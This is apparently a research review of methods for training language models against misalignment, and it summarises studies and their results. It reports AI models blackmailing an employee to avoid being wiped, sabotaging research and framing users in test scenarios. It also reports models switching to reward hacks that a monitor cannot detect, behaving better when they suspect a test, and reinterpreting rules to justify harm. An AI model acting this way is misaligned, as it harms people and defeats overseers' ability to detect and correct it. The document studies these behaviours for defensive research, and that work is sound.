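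The research agenda *Selective modularity* proposes building on this, because present training methods don't guarantee how a model will behave out of distribution. Most of the follow-up work is about removing knowledge from models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined Spanish to a small part of a 64-million-parameter bilingual model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so those tokens could change any part of the network. After they deleted that part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, where deleting a module had nearly the same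 effect as never training on its subject.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply gradient routing to a behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it for a solution and code to test that solution. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, which a monitor detected, or by deleting the check that it had used each number once, which the monitor missed.

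When the researchers penalised the cheating they could detect, the model switched to the kind they couldn't, and used it in about 26% of its answers. For routing, they added two sets of neurons. Training on answers that the monitor flagged could change only the first set, while training on other answers could change both. Deleting the first set after training left almost no cheating of either kind, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. A model trained without the routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

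This result shows less about generalisation than it seems to, because the model was already earning full reward from the detectable cheat and never took up the undetectable one. Routing therefore had little hidden cheating to absorb. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model got extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor couldn't detect "indeed". A penalty taught the model to say "indeed" constantly. Routing, with some penalties mixed in, reduced both detectable and undetectable cheating across the six tasks, even though the model used undetectable cheats throughout training in some of them. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak and acknowledge that routing fails if what the deleted neurons learned from detected cheating doesn't extend to undetected cheating.

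### Copying or merging representations

Unlike the methods above, which keep something out of a model, self-other overlap training tries to add overlap between how the model represents itself and others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) borrow the idea from neuroscience research showing that unusually altruistic people have more of this overlap in their brains. They give a model two versions of a sentence, such as "You intend to steal the {item}" and "Bob intends to steal the {item}", each followed by a request to recommend a room. Training then reduces the squared difference between the model's activations on the two versions at one layer.

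The test gives the model the goal of stealing an expensive object. A burglar called Bob wants the same object and asks the model which room it is in. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

| Deceptive answers | Mistral, 7B | Gemma 2, 27B | CalmeRys, 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
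| "Escape Room", after | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| "Treasure Hunt", after | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

Before training, all three models were deceptive at least 98.8% of the time in the last two scenarios. After training, the two larger models scored slightly lower on a general test of ability. They could still usually tell their own knowledge from Bob's, so training hadn't simply erased the distinction.

The fall is large, and in the larger models it carries over to new stories. But in every scenario a rival asks where something valuable is, and the training sentences come from one of these scenarios. A model that had learned to answer Bob's question as if it had asked the question itself would score just as well, without having become honest about anything else. On a forum, Vaiana accepted that the activations for the honest, self-directed case seem to dominate, and said that this is in some sense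 the intended result. He also said that the paper was only meant to show that the method can remove deception under the conditions it tested. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the claim about generalisation is still mostly untested.

*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) trains one network, the student, to copy the structure of another network's representations. The teacher is a small image classifier that classifies blurred or noisy pictures well, while the student is trained only on clean pictures. For each batch, BIRD measures how similar the teacher's internal representations of each pair of pictures are, and trains the student to reproduce those similarities while still doing its own task. The two networks needn't share an architecture, a dataset or a set of labels.

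The paper reports robust accuracy up to 16% higher than the strongest alternative's, which seems to be a relative figure. In one of the largest gains, average accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose from 20.7% to 24.1%, while the best alternative reached 21.3%. Still, BIRD came first in all nine comparisons, and it helped students up to 25 times the size of their teacher. Results were mixed in a small test with GPT-2 language models. Adding BIRD to ordinary teaching helped on science questions, gave one gain and one loss on commonsense questions, and made no difference on yes/no questions. These tests measured correct answers, so they don't show whether a language model can inherit honesty this way.

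### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Selective Generalization* compared seven ways of teaching a model a task without spoiling its behaviour elsewhere, given only a small set of examples of good behaviour. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give bad medical advice, with about 300 good examples to counter the side effects. With every method, preserving alignment reduced performance on the task. DPO and a simple KL penalty on the good examples gave the best compromises. Mixing the good examples into the training data helped only when they were weighted heavily, and then the model learned less of the task.

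The second experiment used mathematics problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer. The proposed answers were always correct, and the assistant always agreed with them. After training on these problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also agreed with wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. Removing the part of each update that lay along the gradient from good examples gave the best compromise, though the results varied widely between runs.

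*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking. It tests the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. "Preventive steering" adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that training moves the weights less in that direction. "Inoculation" does something similar with a prompt that calls the model an evil assistant. The table averages the results over the four datasets. A high figure in the last column is good, because it means the method didn't stop the model from learning from the training data.

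| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Keeping activations close to the original | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The best overall result came from changing the data. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, then dropped refusals because those made the trained model less coherent. The misaligned models were trained on other domains, so the method didn't require knowing the new fault in advance. Preventive steering was slightly better at stopping the spread, but it failed badly in a reinforcement learning test, where a 3-billion-parameter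 model improved from 66% to 91% on mathematics problems with ordinary training but made no progress or got worse with the evil direction added.

The two studies got different results with the KL penalty, probably because they applied it to different text. In *Selective Generalization* the penalty covered separate examples of good behaviour, which left the model free to change on the task. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data itself, where it directly opposes learning. In one test, where the signs for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy and the penalised model stayed at about zero. Where a developer applies a constraint seems to matter as much as which constraint they choose, and this may also explain why holding activations in place looked promising in the sycophancy experiment but useless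 in the table.

### Does the designer have to know where to look?

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to decide which internal structure matters, and a wrong choice builds in an error. For example, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B model's own misalignment direction cut its bad answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing a direction the researchers had built independently for the same trait didn't reduce them. BIRD has a similar weakness, since a biased teacher can pass on its bias, and a developer who merges a model's representations of itself and others is guessing that deception depends on the distinction between them.

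Absorption is the best reply to this objection. If routing a few labelled examples attracts related unlabelled ones, a developer needs only a rough idea of the fault. The Spanish experiment supports this for knowledge. GRASP finds the direction without labels, but it finds whatever is most consistent and surprising in the data, good or bad. If a developer fine-tuned a model on examples of unusual kindness, GRASP might well remove the kindness. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it. That requires human judgement again, although checking one candidate is much easier than searching for it.

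The claims about keeping a bad trait out of a model are the best tested at a useful model size. Concept ablation, GRASP and most of the methods in Kaczér's study reduced misalignment in 32-billion-parameter models, which are large enough for real work though well behind the frontier. Keeping activations close to the original model's had almost no effect. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, many of which contained cheating. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the model before fine-tuning cheated on about 30% of them. However, they trained only one model per method, and their largest reinforcement learning test used an 8-billion-parameter model.

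There is much less evidence for building in a good trait. Self-other overlap is the only method in this section that researchers have tried for this purpose on large language models, and they tested it on a handful of stories about hidden objects.

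## Training against blackmail: demonstrations compared with reasons

The most detailed public comparison of training data for teaching good behaviour comes from Anthropic, whose models had blackmailed people in a fictional workplace test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that examples of good conduct helped much less than examples in which the model also explained its conduct. If the paper is right about the cause, this is some of the best evidence for the structural account.

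### The blackmail test

The agentic misalignment evaluation comes from a 2025 study led by Aengus Lynch. "Agentic" means that the model acts on its own with tools such as email, instead of only answering a user. In the best-known scenario, the model works for a fictional company and has a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the wipe, object through proper channels, or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on testing a later model, says that all the leading models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were surprisingly likely to blackmail. Anthropic later added scenarios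 in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime.

The models often acknowledged that blackmail was wrong. One wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. According to the system card, earlier Claude models often called blackmail unethical and then decided that their goal justified it. Teaching them that blackmail is wrong would therefore have added little.

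### What safety training had not covered

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, training in other abilities might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might not have covered situations like this one. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used models for chat.

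To check, they ran a smaller version of post-training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly, then levelled off early. If post-training encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the run concentrated on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence against the second explanation.

They hypothesise that a model falls back on its pretraining expectations wherever safety training doesn't reach. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI systems in such stories tend to, which in science fiction is often badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, misbehaved much less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, since training seems to have attached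 good behaviour to one character. It also shows that the attachment was loose, since changing the name was enough to weaken the behaviour.

### From refusals to advice

The team first tried training directly against the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. The team collected Sonnet 4's responses and used another model to discard those in which it acted unethically. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining responses reduced its average misalignment rate across blackmail, research sabotage and framing from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well.

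They then changed how the model produced its responses. They added instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and removed them again before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within society's rules, and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed ethics and values much more, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. (The researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning, so "reasons" here means the explanations in its visible answers.)

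In the third kind of data, the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The existing limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a new threshold, asks what went wrong in that incident, and suggests automating only small, reversible steps. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no chance to blackmail anyone, yet three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

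| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations, 30M tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test hadn't improved results on that assessment.

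This is a problem for the statistical account, because the data least like the test generalised best. However, the advice resembled the test more in subject than in form. The process that generated it began with a one-line description of the problem, which was a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude then picked out relevant principles from the constitution and wrote scenarios to test each one.

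### Did the model learn reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. At least part of the contrast has more ordinary explanations.

One explanation is that the plain refusals were a weak form of demonstration. Sonnet 4 already behaved acceptably in 78% of test runs, so much of the filtered data was text it might have written anyway, and training on it could change little. Removing bad actions may also leave other traces of a bad tendency in the data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on tool-use transcripts after researchers had removed the harmful actions. The model's blackmail rate still rose from 0.6% to 2.6%, and it leaked confidential information significantly more often.

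The plain refusals also gave some reasons. In one published sample, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. Most of its answer is about what will happen if the rival wins. In a sample from the improved dataset, the AI refuses to falsify records and also plans to document the situation and object to an unfair rule through proper channels. The two datasets therefore differed in what the model did besides refusing, as well as in how much it explained.

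The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because cutting several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. The team also left out steps of the advice pipeline one at a time. In this pipeline, Claude drafts a prompt, rewrites it to be more realistic, drafts a response, and rewrites that to fit the constitution. Leaving out the prompt rewrite raised the misalignment rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the response rewrite raised it to 19%, even though the model that drafted the responses had instructions to follow the constitution. Varied and difficult scenarios therefore achieve little without good responses. But the response rewrite could change the advice, the reasons for it and the quality of the writing all at once, so this result doesn't show which of these mattered.

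Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, come closer to separating the effect of values from that of good writing. They ran an adapted version of the same recipe twice, once with Claude's constitution and once with an invented handbook on careful work, which covered topics such as correcting mistakes but no ethics. For each, Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised about 18,000 documents, mostly stories, and the two sets were similar in length and variety. They then trained small add-on modules for models of up to 8 billion parameters, concentrating on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

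The constitution set made that model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), although it included no harmful requests. It also almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information in an agentic misalignment scenario. The handbook set made the model worse at resisting jailbreaks, so varied, well-written text from a capable model is not enough to improve jailbreak resistance, at least in small models. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the constitution set contained both good conduct and explanations of it, while the handbook set contained neither.

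To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers have to keep the rules the same and change only the justification. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this by training separate versions of GPT-OSS-20B on three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing serious harm and gaming evaluations. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second said that the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked for a reason, the model trained on the second constitution cited its constitution, and the model trained on the third cited American interests.

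The reasons made little difference to behaviour. No version did consistently better on tests of misalignment or honesty. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, the models trained on the first two constitutions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original GPT-OSS-20B, and the model with the American justification did so about as often as the original.

This is the most direct of these tests, and it counts against the idea that any explanation will help. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and the American justification was poor. It was that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which doesn't explain what is wrong with harming someone. In earlier work on model spec midtraining, which teaches a model about its rules before fine-tuning, explaining the values behind those rules did help.

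Researchers could settle much of this with one further ablation that keeps the recommendations and the quality of the prose in the rewritten advice but replaces the explanations with equally long passages of practical detail. If misalignment stayed near 1%, the model would have learned from the good judgement in the advice. If it rose towards 19%, the reasons would explain most of the improvement. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the claim that the content of the responses matters far more than how closely the situations resemble the test. That is a narrower claim than Kutasov and colleagues make.

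### Teaching the constitution through documents

If a model falls back on expectations it learned in pretraining, developers can also try to change those expectations. Synthetic document training does this with model-written articles and stories in the style of pretraining text. In a first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution. None of the stories were aimed at blackmail. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories.

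For a larger collection, Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted, revised and scored documents of each subtype. It was told to make some of them neutral about the constitution or critical of it, as real articles would be. Training on constitution documents and stories together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. That is over a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset, but it produced a smaller proportional improvement, though the starting rates differed.

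Models also recalled the constitution less well, and made up more about it, when the team turned the same documents into questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat answer full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant invents things. On open-ended questions about values, documents did only slightly better than questions and answers.

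Adding about 12,000 stories in which the AI character shows good "mental health" reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts. The team couldn't tell whether this psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

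The main risk of teaching a constitution this way is that a model may memorise it without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues think models partly absorb the content, because models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, which suggests that the models do not fully identify with the character in the documents.

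Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a much clearer separation between what a model says and what it does. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional dispatcher of trading ships, who follows a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned the models on decisions where following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

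Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. Documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This agrees with the advice of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that principles and demonstrations work best together. It also suggests that a description of good character has little effect without examples.

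### What survives reinforcement learning

A good disposition is of limited use if later training removes it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary chat and agentic training. The other three were trained first on constitution documents and then on either ordinary conversations, conversations about avoiding harm, or conversations about the model's own values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that began better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in actively behaving well.

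This reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour the documents had taught, so it wasn't a hard test of persistence. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't reduce the risk of reward hacking if the training tasks encouraged it. Khursheed and colleagues tested the harder case by rewarding their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training, but by the end the difference had almost disappeared.

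The models had retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. But they gamed simple writing tasks about half as often as the original model did after the same training, so some of the character persisted outside the coding tasks.

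Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reinforcement learning tasks. Most had consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. They added definitions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied and complex, but kept the user's request the same. With these changes, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Since the tools and system prompts changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does fit the statistical account, because good behaviour had come to depend partly on incidental features of chat training, and varying them made it more general. Placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun levels had a similar effect.

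### The near-zero scores

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs of the test suite. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. This comparison is less informative than the experiments with Sonnet 4 because the models differ in many other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

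Sonnet 4.5's score may also partly reflect its suspicion that it was being tested. On a set of 100 similar temptations, it voiced this suspicion over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed internal representations related to being tested, one at a time. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and to 5% or less in most cases. Suppressing random features had no such effect. Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without any suppression, so recognising the test seems to explain only some of the improvement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate in the original blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%.

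Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation. But in the Haiku 4.5 system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company withheld full results on the expanded test suite because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic wrote that it didn't trust the results on the suite to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. A related problem is that later models may well have been pretrained on text about the blackmail study. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues avoid this problem because they used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before the study appeared.

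## Identical fine-tuning, different values: what a model learns beforehand

The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can change what it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, which describe how a model should behave. Both recommended the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one based them on a liking for affordable things and the other on a liking for American things. The team turned each spec into a collection of synthetic documents and trained a copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each collection. They call this stage midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning.

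Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

### What the cheese test isolates

Most comparisons in alignment research change the fine-tuning examples, so a better result could come from the examples themselves. Here the examples were the same, and the difference must come from what the models had learned before. Bayes' rule shows why. Let A be a model that values affordability and B one that values American things:

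P(A | cheese) / P(B | cheese) = [P(cheese | A) / P(cheese | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both values predict the same cheese preferences, so the first ratio on the right is 1. Fine-tuning therefore does not change the odds between A and B that midtraining produced.

The cheese data still mattered, since models that had the midtraining and some general instruction data but no cheese data generalised less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that midtraining gives affordability a probability of 8%, American values 2% and everything else 90%, and that the cheese preferences are ten times as likely under either value as under everything else. Fine-tuning on those preferences then raises affordability to 42% and American values to 11%, and lowers everything else to 47%. The odds between the two values are still four to one, but affordability is about five times as probable as before.

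The regularities in the fine-tuning data can't explain the difference between the two models. A defender of the statistical account can fairly reply that the documents are also training data and had linked these particular cheeses to a particular value. The experiment shows that developers can supply an explanation in advance and have the model apply it to new subjects, but not that a model will find the intended explanation by itself.

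### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on the agentic misalignment evaluation, the fictional workplace test in which models had resorted to blackmail. The spec they used discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning consisted of single questions and answers without tools, so it looked very different from the test.

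Li and colleagues compared the result with deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. The developer puts the spec in the prompt, has a model reason about the relevant parts before answering, and then trains on the reasoning and the answer with the spec removed from the prompt. The model has to learn to recall and apply the spec unprompted. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, but the comparison used only the first stage.

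| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to this result. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on answers without reasoning also beat the deliberative alignment baseline on both models. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and would rather not train on it directly.

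Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B matched ordinary fine-tuning with about 40 times fewer examples. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the documents. At the highest volumes, up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with reasoning matched midtraining on Qwen3-32B, but both methods were then near zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. On that model, midtraining may have been a more efficient way to reach a result that enough fine-tuning would also have reached.

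De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the Qwen3-32B models that Li's team had released and found that they had also become worse at GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning examples, which Claude had written in a style foreign to Qwen. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions, but not Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions, recovered most of the loss and kept misalignment low.

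A reader in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* worried that the order of training matters. A base model has no identity yet, so it can learn that it is an AI with the character in the documents. A model that already knows what it is might conclude that its developers want a performance, and play along. The reply was that midtraining normally comes before chat training, as in the cheese experiment, but that the blackmail tests used models that had already been through it. The safety results therefore come from the set-up in which this worry is most serious.

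### Dilemmas a model writes for itself

*Model Spec Midtraining* used a stronger model to write its examples. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write its own examples. They gave it a spec, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, and a short list of subjects and dangers. The model wrote dilemmas in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action, so that the right response differed too. It also wrote a checklist for grading each response, and it had to discard or revise any pair it could already answer perfectly. With the spec in view, it wrote 16 responses to each dilemma and picked the one it judged best. It was then trained on that response with the spec removed.

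The pairs are a good idea for the same reason that tied preference data is. The two prompts in each pair are nearly identical, so a model can't get both right by reacting to alarming words or by always refusing.

All the training dilemmas were single-turn, but the gains extended to agents. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 without any loss on matching harmless tasks. However, a version of deliberative alignment with simpler prompts also reduced misalignment from 79.1% to 11.6%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the elaborate dilemmas. The amount of training data also mattered little. The misalignment rate was 9.8% after training on an eighth of the attempts at writing dilemmas, 1.1% after training on a quarter,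 and 3.8% after training on the full set.

Much of the good behaviour depended on the model's reasoning. With reasoning switched off at test time, the trained model misbehaved in 38.4% of cases, compared with 84.0% for the original model. Training had improved its immediate responses, but by less than in the headline result, so a developer who turned off reasoning to save money would lose much of the safety benefit.

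### Bare rules, explained rules and longer rules

Anthropic expects explained rules to generalise better than bare ones, but one could equally argue that explanations are vague and that more detailed rules would cover more cases. Li and colleagues compared explanations with added detail, using three specs that shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third instead added enough subrules to match the second in length. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

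Both additions reduced misalignment and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations may reduce misuse because a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is clear.

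Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that explained rules and detailed rules did about equally well, and both did better than a spec reduced to the titles of its principles. A spec about safety alone reduced misalignment the most, but the score on harmless agent tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Together with the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, in which adding reasons to the same five rules hardly changed behaviour, the comparison is good evidence that detail helps but much weaker evidence that reasons do.

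De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences had less effect. An experiment that didn't test filler sentences could attribute the whole increase to the stated reason, when almost any added sentence would produce part of it.

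Their test on animal welfare comes closer to the ablation missing from *Teaching Claude Why*. They kept the practical recommendation in each training answer but replaced the reasons about animals with ordinary practical ones. The model trained on these answers showed less concern for animals on new questions than models trained with the original reasons. This supports the idea that the stated reasons matter. But the test only scored expressed concern for animals, which the researchers had removed from the training answers, so it doesn't show what the model would do under temptation.

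### Adding well-behaved AI to pretraining

Developers can intervene even earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only what the text said about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's texts and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model picked the misaligned one.

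| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because its scenarios came from a textbook that the team had kept out of the training documents. Each scenario in the middle column had nearly 3,000 training documents about similar situations, so a good score there could be close to recall. The improvement was just as large on the held-out scenarios, although they used the same form of question and covered the same general kinds of danger. Models this small can't do agentic work, so the test measured which action they predicted an AI assistant would take, rather than what they would do with tools and an incentive.

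All the models then went through the same chat fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose earlier training included good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect of the good examples therefore survived the later training, but that training was a mild test. Its safety examples mostly covered people misusing the model, not an AI deceiving its developers or seeking power, and it included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

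Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave much of the same benefit, with a final rate of 15.2% compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on tests of ability fell by two to four points. The method didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

After the later training, the model that had read extra texts about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

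### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, with training closer to a commercial product's. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or add to the effect of the documents.

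On Tice's own scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order didn't hold on tests less like the documents. Good and bad documents led to similar results on five of seven chat tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's model spec. Good documents led to better results on a blackmail scenario, while bad documents led to better results on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three copies' averages didn't differ significantly on tests of agents, which covered covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems.

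On every chat test, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. This counts against the idea that the documents teach a model which character to play, because good and bad stories should then have had opposite effects. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind makes the subject more salient, so that the model later learns good behaviour more efficiently, but they admit that they have no good explanation.

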